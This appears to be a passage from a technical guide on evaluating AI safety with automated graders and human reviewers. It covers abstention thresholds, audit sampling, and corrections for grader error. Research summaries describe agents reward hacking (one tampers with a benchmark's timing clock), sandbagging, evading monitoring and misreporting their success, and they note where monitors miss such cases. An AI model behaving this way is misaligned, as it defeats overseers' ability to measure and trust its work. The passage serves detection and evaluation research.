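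The evaluator has in effect raised the price of a review. At a price of 12, the usual formulas have the grader pass responses below 0.06 and fail those above 0.40, which leaves exactly 400 for review. This price matches the demand for reviews to the hours available and isn't what anyone actually pays. Any price between 8 and 16 would do the same in this example. When reviewers are scarce, the thresholds therefore depend on capacity rather than the real price of a review.

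The same calculation shows whether to ask for more staff. Another 40 hours would cost 2,000 and save 3,200. If reviewers are on salary and have time to spare, an additional review costs almost nothing, so the grader should abstain more often than it would at the official price.

This assumes the aim is to correct individual verdicts. If the aim is only to estimate the unsafe rate, reviewers would do better to read 400 of the abstentions at random, because the share of unsafe responses among those read from a queue sorted by risk is a poor guide to the share among the rest. With 60 unsafe responses among the 800, a random half would usually give an estimate of between 45 and 75 unsafe responses, which moves the overall unsafe rate by at most 0.15 percentage points.

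Cases also have to reach the queue. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that Anthropic meant for internal use but that was also active on about 50,000 contractors' accounts. The setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. An evaluator can catch this sort of fault by sending a few known test cases through the whole system and checking that they arrive.

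### False alarms at scale

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic decides which conversations people should look at first. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

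On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI classifier, so they don't show how often either one is right. But Anthropic says self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods missed.

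Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. At these rates, the system would flag 780 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would need nearly 1,100 hours to read every flagged conversation at six minutes each, and they would spend 93% of that time on false alarms. The priority score matters a great deal because reviewers will never reach the bottom of the list.

False alarms are a bigger problem with agents. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that METR (2025) had compiled and labelled. The transcripts include reward hacking, where an agent exploits a loophole instead of doing its task, and sandbagging, where it deliberately underperforms. In METR's own tests, the best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while raising false alarms on 5% of the harmless ones. Hall and Thompson's auditors used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra,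 and caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging at the same false-alarm rate.

A 5% false-alarm rate is high when misbehaviour is rare. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Around 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and around 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. If an auditor caught 90% of the sessions with one of these behaviours and raised false alarms on 5% of the rest, it would correctly flag about 155 sessions and wrongly flag about 421. Reviewing all of them at half an hour per transcript would take about 290 hours. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

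Real misbehaviour may also be harder to spot than METR's examples. METR found many of its reward-hacking runs through keyword searches and anomalous scores, and it produced the sandbagging runs by instructing a model to misbehave. It warns that the prompted examples are often obvious. Even so, METR's transcripts are harder to grade than shorter material. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines several collections of reward hacking. The four strongest graders it tested were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on METR's transcripts and another set of long transcripts than on the remaining open-ended sources.

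False alarms are more likely when an agent honestly fails a task, because the transcript can look like cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes, and finds that a more capable monitor is better at telling cheating from honest failure. This is a good reason to try a stronger grader on failed runs before giving them to people.

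Training can also create false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an AI auditor for finding concerning behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They then based the reward on a grader's comparison of two investigations of the same model, and had to mix in models with no planted misbehaviour to keep false alarms low.

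People reviewing an automated system's flags can catch problems the system misses. When Anthropic tested its pre-deployment audit on three models that would commit sabotage, its automated auditor exposed only one. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The scores were accurate enough to guide the person's search, even though the automated auditor didn't draw the right conclusion.

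### How far to trust the reviewers

Reviewers also make mistakes, and the cost formula should use their error rates on this particular queue. An evaluator can measure those rates by mixing in cases with known verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a similar, small check in which one of its researchers judged 163 cases that JEV or GPT-6 had apparently got wrong, plus 20 controls, without seeing the original labels or either grader's output.

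Some cases have no clear answer even after careful review. When people reviewed the 69 JudgeBench pairs where JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, their verdict was indecisive on 11. Reviewers, like graders, should be able to abstain and give a reason. The original labels can also be wrong. In the same exercise, the evidence didn't support the labels on 24 of the 26 factual answers that both graders had supposedly misjudged.

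A second reviewer helps when mistakes are careless. If two people each miss 10% of unsafe responses, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But if either of them can fail a response, and each wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, the pair will wrongly fail nearly 10%. Reviewing everything twice would also halve the number of cases people can cover in 40 hours. It makes more sense to have a second person check only the responses the first one passes, and only for serious harms.

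People searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage scans, tend to miss it more often than they would if it were common. Only 60 of the 800 abstentions in the running example are unsafe, so a reviewer would see about 12 safe responses for each unsafe one. It's uncertain how much this affects people reading transcripts, who have more time than baggage screeners.

Adding known unsafe cases to the queue helps here as well, because it makes unsafe responses less rare and shows how many the reviewers miss. Adding 40 to a queue of 400 takes another four hours. If reviewers missed 4 of the 40, their estimated miss rate would be 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. The added cases should come from real past evaluations, since reviewers may learn to recognise artificial ones. They should also include some known safe cases, or reviewers could score well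 by failing everything that looks unusual.

People often accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias). A reviewer who sees "probably safe, 88%" above a response may just be confirming the grader's guess. The simplest remedy is to hide the verdict and score until the reviewer has decided. The *BAITBENCH* reviewers worked this way, and GPT-6 likewise did not receive JEV's choice in the cascade. The evaluator can then reveal the grader's verdict, let the reviewer reconsider, and record both decisions. If reviewers nearly always switch to the grader's verdict, even in cases where it is known to be wrong, their revised decisions are of little use.

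This conflicts somewhat with the advice that a grader should explain why it abstained. A compromise is to show reviewers the open question and the strongest passages on each side, but not which way the grader leaned. AI reviewers can defer too. According to Hall and Thompson, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

**Fatigue.** At six minutes each, 400 responses would fill one person's working week, at 80 verdicts a day. Four people could do the same work in two hours a day each. The evaluator should spread the known cases evenly through each session to see whether reviewers miss more of them towards the end. If they do, sessions should be shorter, even if fewer responses get reviewed.

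**Distressing material.** The grader may send people a concentrated stream of material about abuse, suicide or violence. Reviewers should be able to decline a category, and no one should have to spend all day on the worst one. Evaluators can also reduce how much reviewers see by blurring images by default, grouping near-identical responses so that someone reads only one, and letting reviewers stop as soon as they find a clear violation.

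Showing reviewers only the relevant excerpts would further reduce their exposure and save time on long transcripts, but it makes them depend on whatever picked the excerpts. In *RH-Detect*, a strong grader did about as well with excerpts as with full transcripts, but it did worse when a weaker model had picked the excerpts. People would probably have the same problem, so they need access to the full transcript whenever an excerpt leaves them unsure.

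## Finding confident errors that abstention misses

Reviewers who see only the cases where a grader abstains miss the verdicts it gets wrong with high confidence. A threshold sorts verdicts by confidence alone, so it can't separate a mistake at 0.99 from the correct verdicts at 0.99. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable, because even a perfectly calibrated grader is wrong on one in a hundred verdicts at that level. Others are systematic, as when a grader consistently misclassifies one type of response with high confidence.

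*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found such a blind spot in JEV, the cheap grader from the cascade experiments. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, JEV passed 30 (11.2%) with a confidence of at least 0.93, the threshold for accepting its verdict without a second grader. It did not fail any harmless responses with that much confidence. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident false passes to 1.9% of the harmful responses but increased the share of all responses that needed a second grader from 19% to 63%. JEV's calibration error on this test was only 0.014, so good calibration did not rule out these errors.

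An evaluator with labelled cases can count these errors directly. Lek and colleagues report an "overconfident error rate", the share of all test cases that a grader gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guards they tested but did poorly on this measure. For safety work, it makes sense to calculate the rate separately for passes and fails.

### New tests and new models

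*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides stark evidence that a grader's accuracy may not carry over to new material. The researchers used five methods to try to get harmful answers from four open-weight models. An automated grader called StrongREJECT scored every response, and people then labelled 6,642 of the responses it had flagged as harmful. They rated 5,205 of these harmless and 1,437 harmful, so by the human labels, 78% of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were wrong. The paper swaps the two percentages, printing "78%" beside the harmful count and "22%" beside the harmless one.

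The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. The graders' accuracy was often close to that. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and on 58% of Gemma-27B's. Moving the threshold could not have helped much. Another grader, JailJudge, gave harm scores that separated Llama-3.1-8B's harmful responses from its harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

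These figures don't describe a whole evaluation. Most attempts to elicit harm fail, and the study left out the many plain refusals that StrongREJECT passed and that nearly any grader would get right. The study also provides little evidence about false passes, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed. Finally, the human labellers counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, so a grader with a narrower definition of harm would look wrong on such cases.

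The HarmBench classifier did far better in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), where it was right on 90% of 596 human-labeled responses. Its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 0.835, and its recall (the share of harmful responses it caught) was 0.974. But those responses came from the set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate this classifier. The filtering in *A Coin Flip for Safety* accounts for part of the gap between 90% and 45%, so new material doesn't explain all of it. Still, a team that had seen only the 90% result would have had no reason to expect the 45%.

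Gao also tested three small general-purpose models on the same responses. The published figures imply that 270 of the 596 responses were harmful, which gives these counts:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Harmful responses passed (of 270) | Harmless responses failed (of 326) | Share of all responses marked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 7 | 52 | 53% |
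| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 95 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 223 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 254 | 2 | 3% |

The true share is 45%, so the same responses could look slightly worse than they are or almost entirely safe, depending on the grader. Gao did not tune the prompts for the general-purpose models, which are much weaker than current graders, so their low recall may be a poor guide to how a good grader would do in late 2026. The precision figures are still a useful warning, because Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision of the four but missed 83% of the harmful responses. A team that checked only the responses this grader failed would have thought it excellent.

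### Unfamiliar words and changed rules

A grader may not know a slang term or an event newer than its training data. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, wrote 194 requests whose safety depended on such terms and gave them to 13 graders. Adding an explanation of the term to the prompt raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%, so a short glossary is an easy fix once someone has noticed the problem.

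The graders had more trouble with altered policies. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even neutral information. On one set of requests in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the graders changed only about 5%. Even if all those changes were right, about a tenth of the verdicts still followed the old policy.

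The graders were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, so they seem to have relied largely on a notion of safety from their training. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the graders changed their verdicts more than twice as often. This suggests they had understood the new rules well enough. An evaluator with an unusual policy could try neutral labels.

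In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, the graders agreed far less about financial advice than about violence, so an abstention threshold set mostly on violent material might accept too many verdicts on financial advice.

### Style and framing

Graders can also react to how a response sounds. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 graders which of two responses was safer. When the responses differed only in that one had an apologetic tone, the right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. The effect was much smaller in realistic comparisons between different models' responses, where apologetic wording moved the win rate by at most 15 percentage points. That would still be enough to reverse a close comparison between two models that comply equally often but differ in how much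 they apologise.

Graders that agreed more closely with people were not necessarily harder to sway. Panels of carefully chosen graders did better than single graders but were still sensitive to style. All 11 graders date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones. Gao similarly found that harmless-looking framing can flip a grader's verdict even when the harmful content remains.

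### Blind spots that graders share

Running a second grader on the accepted verdicts can catch only the errors it doesn't share with the first. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that JEV confidently passed, and WildGuard passed 16. If their errors were unrelated, JEV and Llama Guard 3 would have shared only about three.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found even more overlap in general grading of essays, dialogue and other text. They took JEV's 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven tests, and checked how three general-purpose models had graded the same items. The other model gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. The overlap was greatest where JEV was most confident, and a cascade never sends those items for a second opinion. Some of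 these errors are debatable, since the human raters had been split on most of them.

Larger panels have the same weakness. In Kohli's test of nine models, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when only one of three graders was right about a response, a fourth was right 34% to 45% of the time. Choosing graders from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. A second grader is still worth running because it catches some confident errors, but its agreement doesn't show that the remaining verdicts are correct.

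### Selecting outputs by the grader's score

Confident errors become much more common when someone uses the grader's score to choose which outputs to keep. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent. If a tester generates 500 harmless responses to one request and counts the attack as a success when the grader fails any of them, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. One attack method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it looked like the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers accounted for responses the grader had wrongly failed.

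Training a model on the grader's verdicts can have the opposite effect and leave behind unsafe responses that the grader passes. In the running example, the grader passes 20 of the 200 unsafe responses and fails or abstains on the other 180. Suppose training removes 90% of those 180 but only 25% of the 20. Then 33 unsafe responses remain, and the grader passes 15 of them. The model has become much safer and the grader hasn't changed, but the share of unsafe responses that pass has risen from 10% to 45%.

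Lee and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained two small models to score well with JEV. In all 11 runs that used JEV's probability as the reward, harmful outputs that JEV confidently passed became rarer, but in most of those runs they made up a larger share of the remaining harmful outputs. In both runs where the reward depended only on whether JEV's probability of harm was below 0.5, they became more common. These trends depend on using another guard, Qwen3Guard, as the reference for what is harmful, and it may miss some of the same harmful outputs as JEV.

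People then labelled 200 responses from late in training and found ten harmful ones that JEV had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini, the system's second grader, also passed all ten, and frontier models caught at most one. Ten cases are few, but this kind of error matters most here, and neither abstention nor a stronger grader would have found more than one of them.

### Confident errors on agent transcripts

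METR's MALT dataset of labelled transcripts contains 10,919 agent runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. The best monitors separated reward hacking from harmless runs with an AUROC of 0.96, and sandbagging from harmless runs with an AUROC of 0.91.

Some of the monitors' errors were far from borderline. In one run, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster tampered with the clock that timed it. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, with the explanation that nobody had interfered with the timing. No threshold above 0 would have caught this. Monitors also rarely gave scores between the two extremes, so few runs could be picked for review because of a middling score. METR used other methods to find a few more obvious cheats that its monitors had missed.

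MALT includes only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking and none of severe sandbagging. Some sandbagging may be undetectable from a transcript, because deliberate underperformance can look just like a weaker model's best performance.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Asking monitors to quote their evidence reduced misses on explicit safety violations but sharply increased false alarms, a drawback to weigh against the quotations' usefulness to reviewers.

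The benchmark also shows that training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour may do little to help it catch another. Yang and colleagues trained a small monitor on insecure code, and its miss rate on similar cases fell from 59% to zero. But on coding tasks where the model gamed the evaluation, its miss rate rose from 49% to 86%. After training on all the available kinds of misbehaviour, it still missed 70% of this gaming. The monitors gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the study doesn't show how confident they were when they missed something.

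Grader error rates may also fail to carry over between agents whose transcripts differ in length. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three graders that judged whether web agents had completed their tasks. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. When the analysis corrected one agent's success rate using grader error rates measured on the other agents, the results ranged from 19 percentage points too low to 10 too high. The graders were judging success rather than safety, and the longer runs may have differed in other ways. Still, thresholds set on an agent that finishes in ten steps may not work for one that takes two hundred.

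Newer graders still make mistakes on short transcripts. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people agreed on the safety of 128 out of 160 four-turn agent runs. GPT-5.4 gave a different verdict on 19 of those 128.

Some of these errors are avoidable. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash complete transcripts, including every tool call, and the source code of the benchmark's own checks. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that those checks had caught by comparing the tool calls with fixed rules. When the full system logs were added to its prompt, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. If a program can check a rule, the evaluator should run the program instead of relying on a grader's reading of the transcript.

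### Auditing a random sample of accepted verdicts

To find confident errors, people have to check a random sample of the verdicts that nobody has questioned, including passes. If they check only the least confident passes, or those that a second grader disputes, they will miss the blind spots that the graders share.

Suppose people audit 300 of the 8,900 passes in the running example, which takes 30 hours at six minutes each, and find no unsafe response. As with the labelled set, up to about 1% of the passes (89 of the 8,900) could still be unsafe. An audit of this size is much better at detecting large problems:

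| True share of passes that are unsafe | Unsafe responses expected among 300 audited passes | Chance that the audit contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (20 of 8,900, as in the running example) | 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 1% | 3 | 95% |
| 2% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 15 | Almost 100% |

If 2% of the responses that the grader passes from a new model are unsafe, an audit of 300 of those passes will almost certainly find at least one. This assumes that the auditors recognise every unsafe response they read.

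If such an audit finds even one unsafe response, correcting its label is not enough, because there are probably others like it. The evaluator should work out which feature misled the grader, such as a slang term, a harm category or an unusually long transcript, and search the other responses it passed for the same feature. Until someone has fixed the cause, the grader should abstain on every case with that feature, however confident it is.

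Fails need fewer audits when so many of them are wrong. In the running example, a random 30 would contain about 18 mistakes.

A team can add a targeted sample to the random one, perhaps of passes that a second grader disputes. When Lee and colleagues did this, people judged 13.3% of the disputed passes harmful. Ameur and colleagues recommend giving every case a known, nonzero chance of being audited, even if suspicious cases get a higher one. A team needs those probabilities to correct the overall score using the audit.

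Auditors also shouldn't keep checking the running result and stop when it looks good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every agent run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Confidence sequences, which are designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5% of them, but their intervals were wider. It is simpler to fix the number of audited cases in advance.

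### When to recalibrate

Some events call for a new check of the thresholds even if nothing looks wrong:

| Event | Why the old thresholds may fail | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new tested model, or new tools for an agent | Its responses may differ in style, length or type of violation | Label a fresh random sample |
| A new type of test, attack, language or harm category | The grader may misread unfamiliar material | Label a fresh random sample |
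| A new grader version or a reworded prompt | The same score may mean something different | Rerun the old labelled cases |
| A changed rubric | The grader may keep applying the old standard | Relabel the affected cases and rerun them |
| Training the tested model on the grader's verdicts | The remaining harm may be harm that the grader passes | Audit more passes |

The old labelled cases can reveal a change in the grader but not a change in the material it grades. If a new model under test writes in a style that the grader misreads, the grader will still do as well as before on the old cases.

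Lee and colleagues spent only $0.14 rerunning 4,324 cases on an updated version of the grader JEV. The new version agreed with the old one on more than 98% of verdicts and confidently passed 29 harmful responses instead of 30. The threshold of 0.93 still met its accuracy target. Choosing a new threshold from scratch would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two cases, so they kept 0.93. Moving a threshold only when it fails the check is a good rule for other evaluators too.

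Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that most of their graders ran under undated model names, so the same name could return different verdicts later. An evaluator should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and otherwise rerun a small set of known cases before each evaluation. Small differences between runs are normal. In five identical runs, JEV changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of items.

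The tested system can also change without a new release. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Remembering More, Risking More* that when agents stored notes from earlier tasks, violations caused by those notes tended to increase as the notes accumulated. If a threshold is set in an agent's first week, the material it is applied to may therefore be different after several months.

Between these events, several signs can show that conditions have drifted:

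- **The abstention rate changes.** In the running example it is 8%. Chance alone would rarely move it by more than about 0.8 percentage points between two evaluations of 10,000 independent responses. A rise suggests unfamiliar material. A fall may mean that the cases have become easier, or that the grader has become confident about things it gets wrong.
- **The share of passes changes** in one harm category but not in the others.
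- **Reviewers find a different share of unsafe cases among the abstentions.** It is 7.5% in the running example.
- **A second grader disputes more of the accepted verdicts** than it used to.
- **The grader starts to fail known cases** that it used to get right.
- **Audits find more errors** than the evaluator measured when setting the thresholds.

Any of the first four signs could have a harmless cause, such as the tested model becoming safer, so each is a reason to label more cases before moving a threshold. The first five can also all stay the same while confident errors increase, so the random audits should continue even when the other signs look normal.

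## Reporting results when some cases have no verdict

Someone deciding whether to release a model may see only one number from an evaluation, the share of responses that were unsafe. In the running example with abstention, the grader passed 8,900 of the 10,000 responses, failed 300 and abstained on 800. The headline number depends on what the evaluator does with the 800:

| Treatment of the abstentions | Calculation | Reported unsafe rate |
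|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 300 / 9,200 | 3.3% |
| Count them all as safe | 300 / 10,000 | 3.0% |
| Count them all as unsafe | 1,100 / 10,000 | 11.0% |

If the release limit were 3.2%, the model would meet it with the abstentions counted as safe and miss it with them dropped.

Counting all 800 abstentions as passes gives a failure rate of 3%, and counting them all as fails gives 11%. The true rate is 2%. It falls outside this range because the bounds are calculated as if the other 9,200 verdicts were correct, but 180 of the 300 fails are false failures. Such bounds are worth publishing because they show how much the abstentions could matter, but they are not a confidence interval.

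### Recovering the true rate

To find the true rate, people have to check some of the issued verdicts as well as the abstentions. Suppose they review every abstention and every fail, plus a random 10% of the passes:

| Grader's decision | Responses | Checked | Unsafe responses found | Estimated unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8,900 | 890 | 2 | 20 |
| Abstain | 800 | 800 | 60 | 60 |
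| Fail | 300 | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,990 | 182 | 200 |

Each audited pass stands for ten, so the estimate is 200 unsafe responses, or 2.0%.

All the sampling error comes from the passes. Finding 2 unsafe responses among 890 audited passes gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 72 among all 8,900, so the overall unsafe rate could be between 1.8% and 2.5%. If 20 of the 8,900 were unsafe, an audit of this size would find none of them about 12% of the time.

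The grader's miss rate is much less certain. It seems to have passed 20 of 200 unsafe responses, or 10%, but the same interval allows anything from 1% to 29%. An evaluation can therefore measure the tested model quite precisely while leaving its grader's miss rate highly uncertain.

These figures assume that the reviewers are right. Reviewers who wrongly fail 5% of safe responses, as in the earlier cost example, would fail about 44 safe responses in the audit of passes, and scaling up would turn those into 444. If they also missed 10% of unsafe responses, the estimated rate would be 6.7%, the same as the forced grader's. A second check of every unsafe label is therefore especially important in the audit of passes.

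### Why abstentions are not a random sample

Dropping the abstentions makes the unsafe rate too low because the grader abstains on doubtful cases. These cases are unsafe 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the responses that got a verdict. Even if people corrected every wrong verdict, the reported rate would be 1.5% instead of 2%. Dropping the abstentions would do little harm if the grader abstained at random.

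In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) treat abstentions as missing data and ask how well a classifier would have scored if it had been made to answer every case. The answered cases can be used to estimate this only if every kind of input has some chance of being answered. A grader with a fixed threshold doesn't meet this condition because it always abstains on the same cases, and it could be arbitrarily bad at them. The same problem applies to the unsafe rate. Without further assumptions, no adjustment to the 9,200 issued verdicts can show how many of the 800 abstentions are unsafe, so someone has to review at least a random sample of them.

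Dropping abstentions can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a grader judges 1,000 responses from each of two models, and every verdict it issues is correct:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 950 | 780 |
| Fails | 30 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 20 | 200 |
| Unsafe responses among the abstentions | 2 | 40 |
| Unsafe rate with abstentions dropped | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Unsafe rate with abstentions counted as safe or unsafe | 3% to 5% | 2% to 22% |
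| True unsafe rate | 3.2% | 6.0% |

Model B looks safer when the evaluator drops the abstentions, but it is nearly twice as unsafe. Perhaps it puts harmful details into vague answers that the grader can't judge. The evaluator could have seen from the overlapping bounds that the verdicts alone weren't enough to rank the models.

### Refusals and unreadable verdicts

Grader refusals and unreadable outputs aren't random. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which compares defences against jailbreaks, the main grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses (3%). One type of attack accounted for 197 of these refusals, and a second grader judged 152 of those responses harmful. Counting the refusals as safe would have understated that attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence they affected.

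Software can miss refusals because providers signal them differently. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a program that recognises only one provider's signal would record a refusal rate of zero for all the others. The paper reports refusals separately and compares graders only on cases that all of them answered. It also gives a worst-case figure, because a grader that refuses hard cases would otherwise be tested on easier ones.

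Unreadable outputs may change some results and not others. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) measures how far each tested model's result moves when the grader's prompt changes. The grader, Claude Sonnet, produced unreadable verdicts 4.6% of the time. DeepSeek V3's result moved by about 25 percentage points whether these verdicts were dropped, counted as safe or counted as harmful. GPT-4.1's result moved by 2.1 points when they were dropped and 5.5 when they were counted as harmful. The average over six models rose only from 11.5 to 13.7 points, so an evaluator should repeat this check for each tested model.

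Leaving out cases with no verdict can make the lower end of such a range too high. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests whether rewording changes a grader's verdict, and Gemini Flash gave unreadable output on 153 of 735 pairs. The upper end of the reported range counts all of these as changed verdicts, while the lower end leaves them out. If 10% of the 582 readable pairs changed and none of the unreadable ones did, the rate among all 735 would be 7.9%.

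The right denominator depends on whether the evaluation is measuring the grader or the model being tested. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests small models as graders and labels unreadable verdicts "Undefined". Its accuracy formula counts these as wrong, and it reports the share of readable verdicts alongside accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.4% with reasoning, but would have scored 80.1% on its readable verdicts alone. Counting unreadable verdicts as wrong is fair when measuring the grader's performance. But an unreadable verdict is not evidence that the tested model was safe or harmful, so an evaluation of that model should keep the case in the total as unresolved until another grader or a person has judged it.

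### Correcting a rate for known grader error

Evaluators who can't review thousands of responses can measure the grader's error rates on a small labelled set and correct the headline number. Let t be the share of unsafe responses that the grader fails, f the share of safe responses that it fails, and θ the true unsafe rate. With a verdict on every case,

share failed = tθ + f(1 − θ),

which rearranges to

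θ = (share failed − f) / (t − f).

The forced grader in the running example failed 6.7% of responses, with t = 0.90 and f = 0.05. The corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the graded cases and the labelled set.

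The formula is exact only if t and f are exact. If the true f were 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 3.1%. With 1,000 randomly chosen labelled responses, 20 of them unsafe, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.7%. The 1,000 human labels alone give a margin of about ±0.9 percentage points, roughly half as wide, so the evaluator would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader.

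Grading more responses hardly helps. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this reduces the uncertainty in the share failed but not in t or f. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, then using the remaining labels where they narrow the interval most. In the running example, nearly all of them should go to safe responses, because f causes most of the uncertainty.

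The formula can't correct a grader that passes everything, because t and f are then both zero and it would divide by zero.

### Combining many grader verdicts with few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labelled set to measure the grader's average error, without estimating t and f separately. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The steps are:

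1. Calculate the share of unlabelled responses that the grader fails (6.7% in the running example).
2. On a random labelled set, subtract the share that the grader fails from the share that people fail (2.0% − 6.7% = −4.7 percentage points).
3. Add the two results (6.7% − 4.7% = 2.0%).

A tuned version of PPI multiplies the grader's verdicts by a number λ in both steps. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased.

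Here are the approximate 95% margins of error for the forced grader, with 1,000 random human labels and 9,000 other graded responses. The second column keeps the same t and f but makes half the responses unsafe:

| Method | 2% unsafe | 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.7 points | ±2.3 points |
| PPI | ±1.5 points | ±2.0 points |
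| Tuned PPI | ±0.8 points | ±1.8 points |

This order matches the theory. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that the best choice of λ makes it as precise as possible. But at 2% prevalence, plain PPI is worse than the human labels alone. The grader disagrees with people on 5.1% of responses while only 2% are unsafe, so the correction adds more noise than the extra verdicts remove. Tuned PPI sets λ to about 0.24 and gets a little information from the grader, but the 9,000 extra verdicts improve precision only as much as about 260 more human labels would.

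When unsafe responses are rare, the grader is more useful for choosing which responses people should read. The review of all abstentions, all fails and a tenth of the passes took 1,990 human verdicts and gave an interval from 1.8% to 2.5%. The same number of human verdicts on randomly chosen responses would have given roughly 1.4% to 2.6%.

PPI can also handle abstentions, because the grader's output doesn't have to be 0 or 1. An evaluator could score each abstention as the estimated probability that the case is unsafe, even if that probability is badly calibrated. The labelled set must be a random sample of all cases, including the abstentions.

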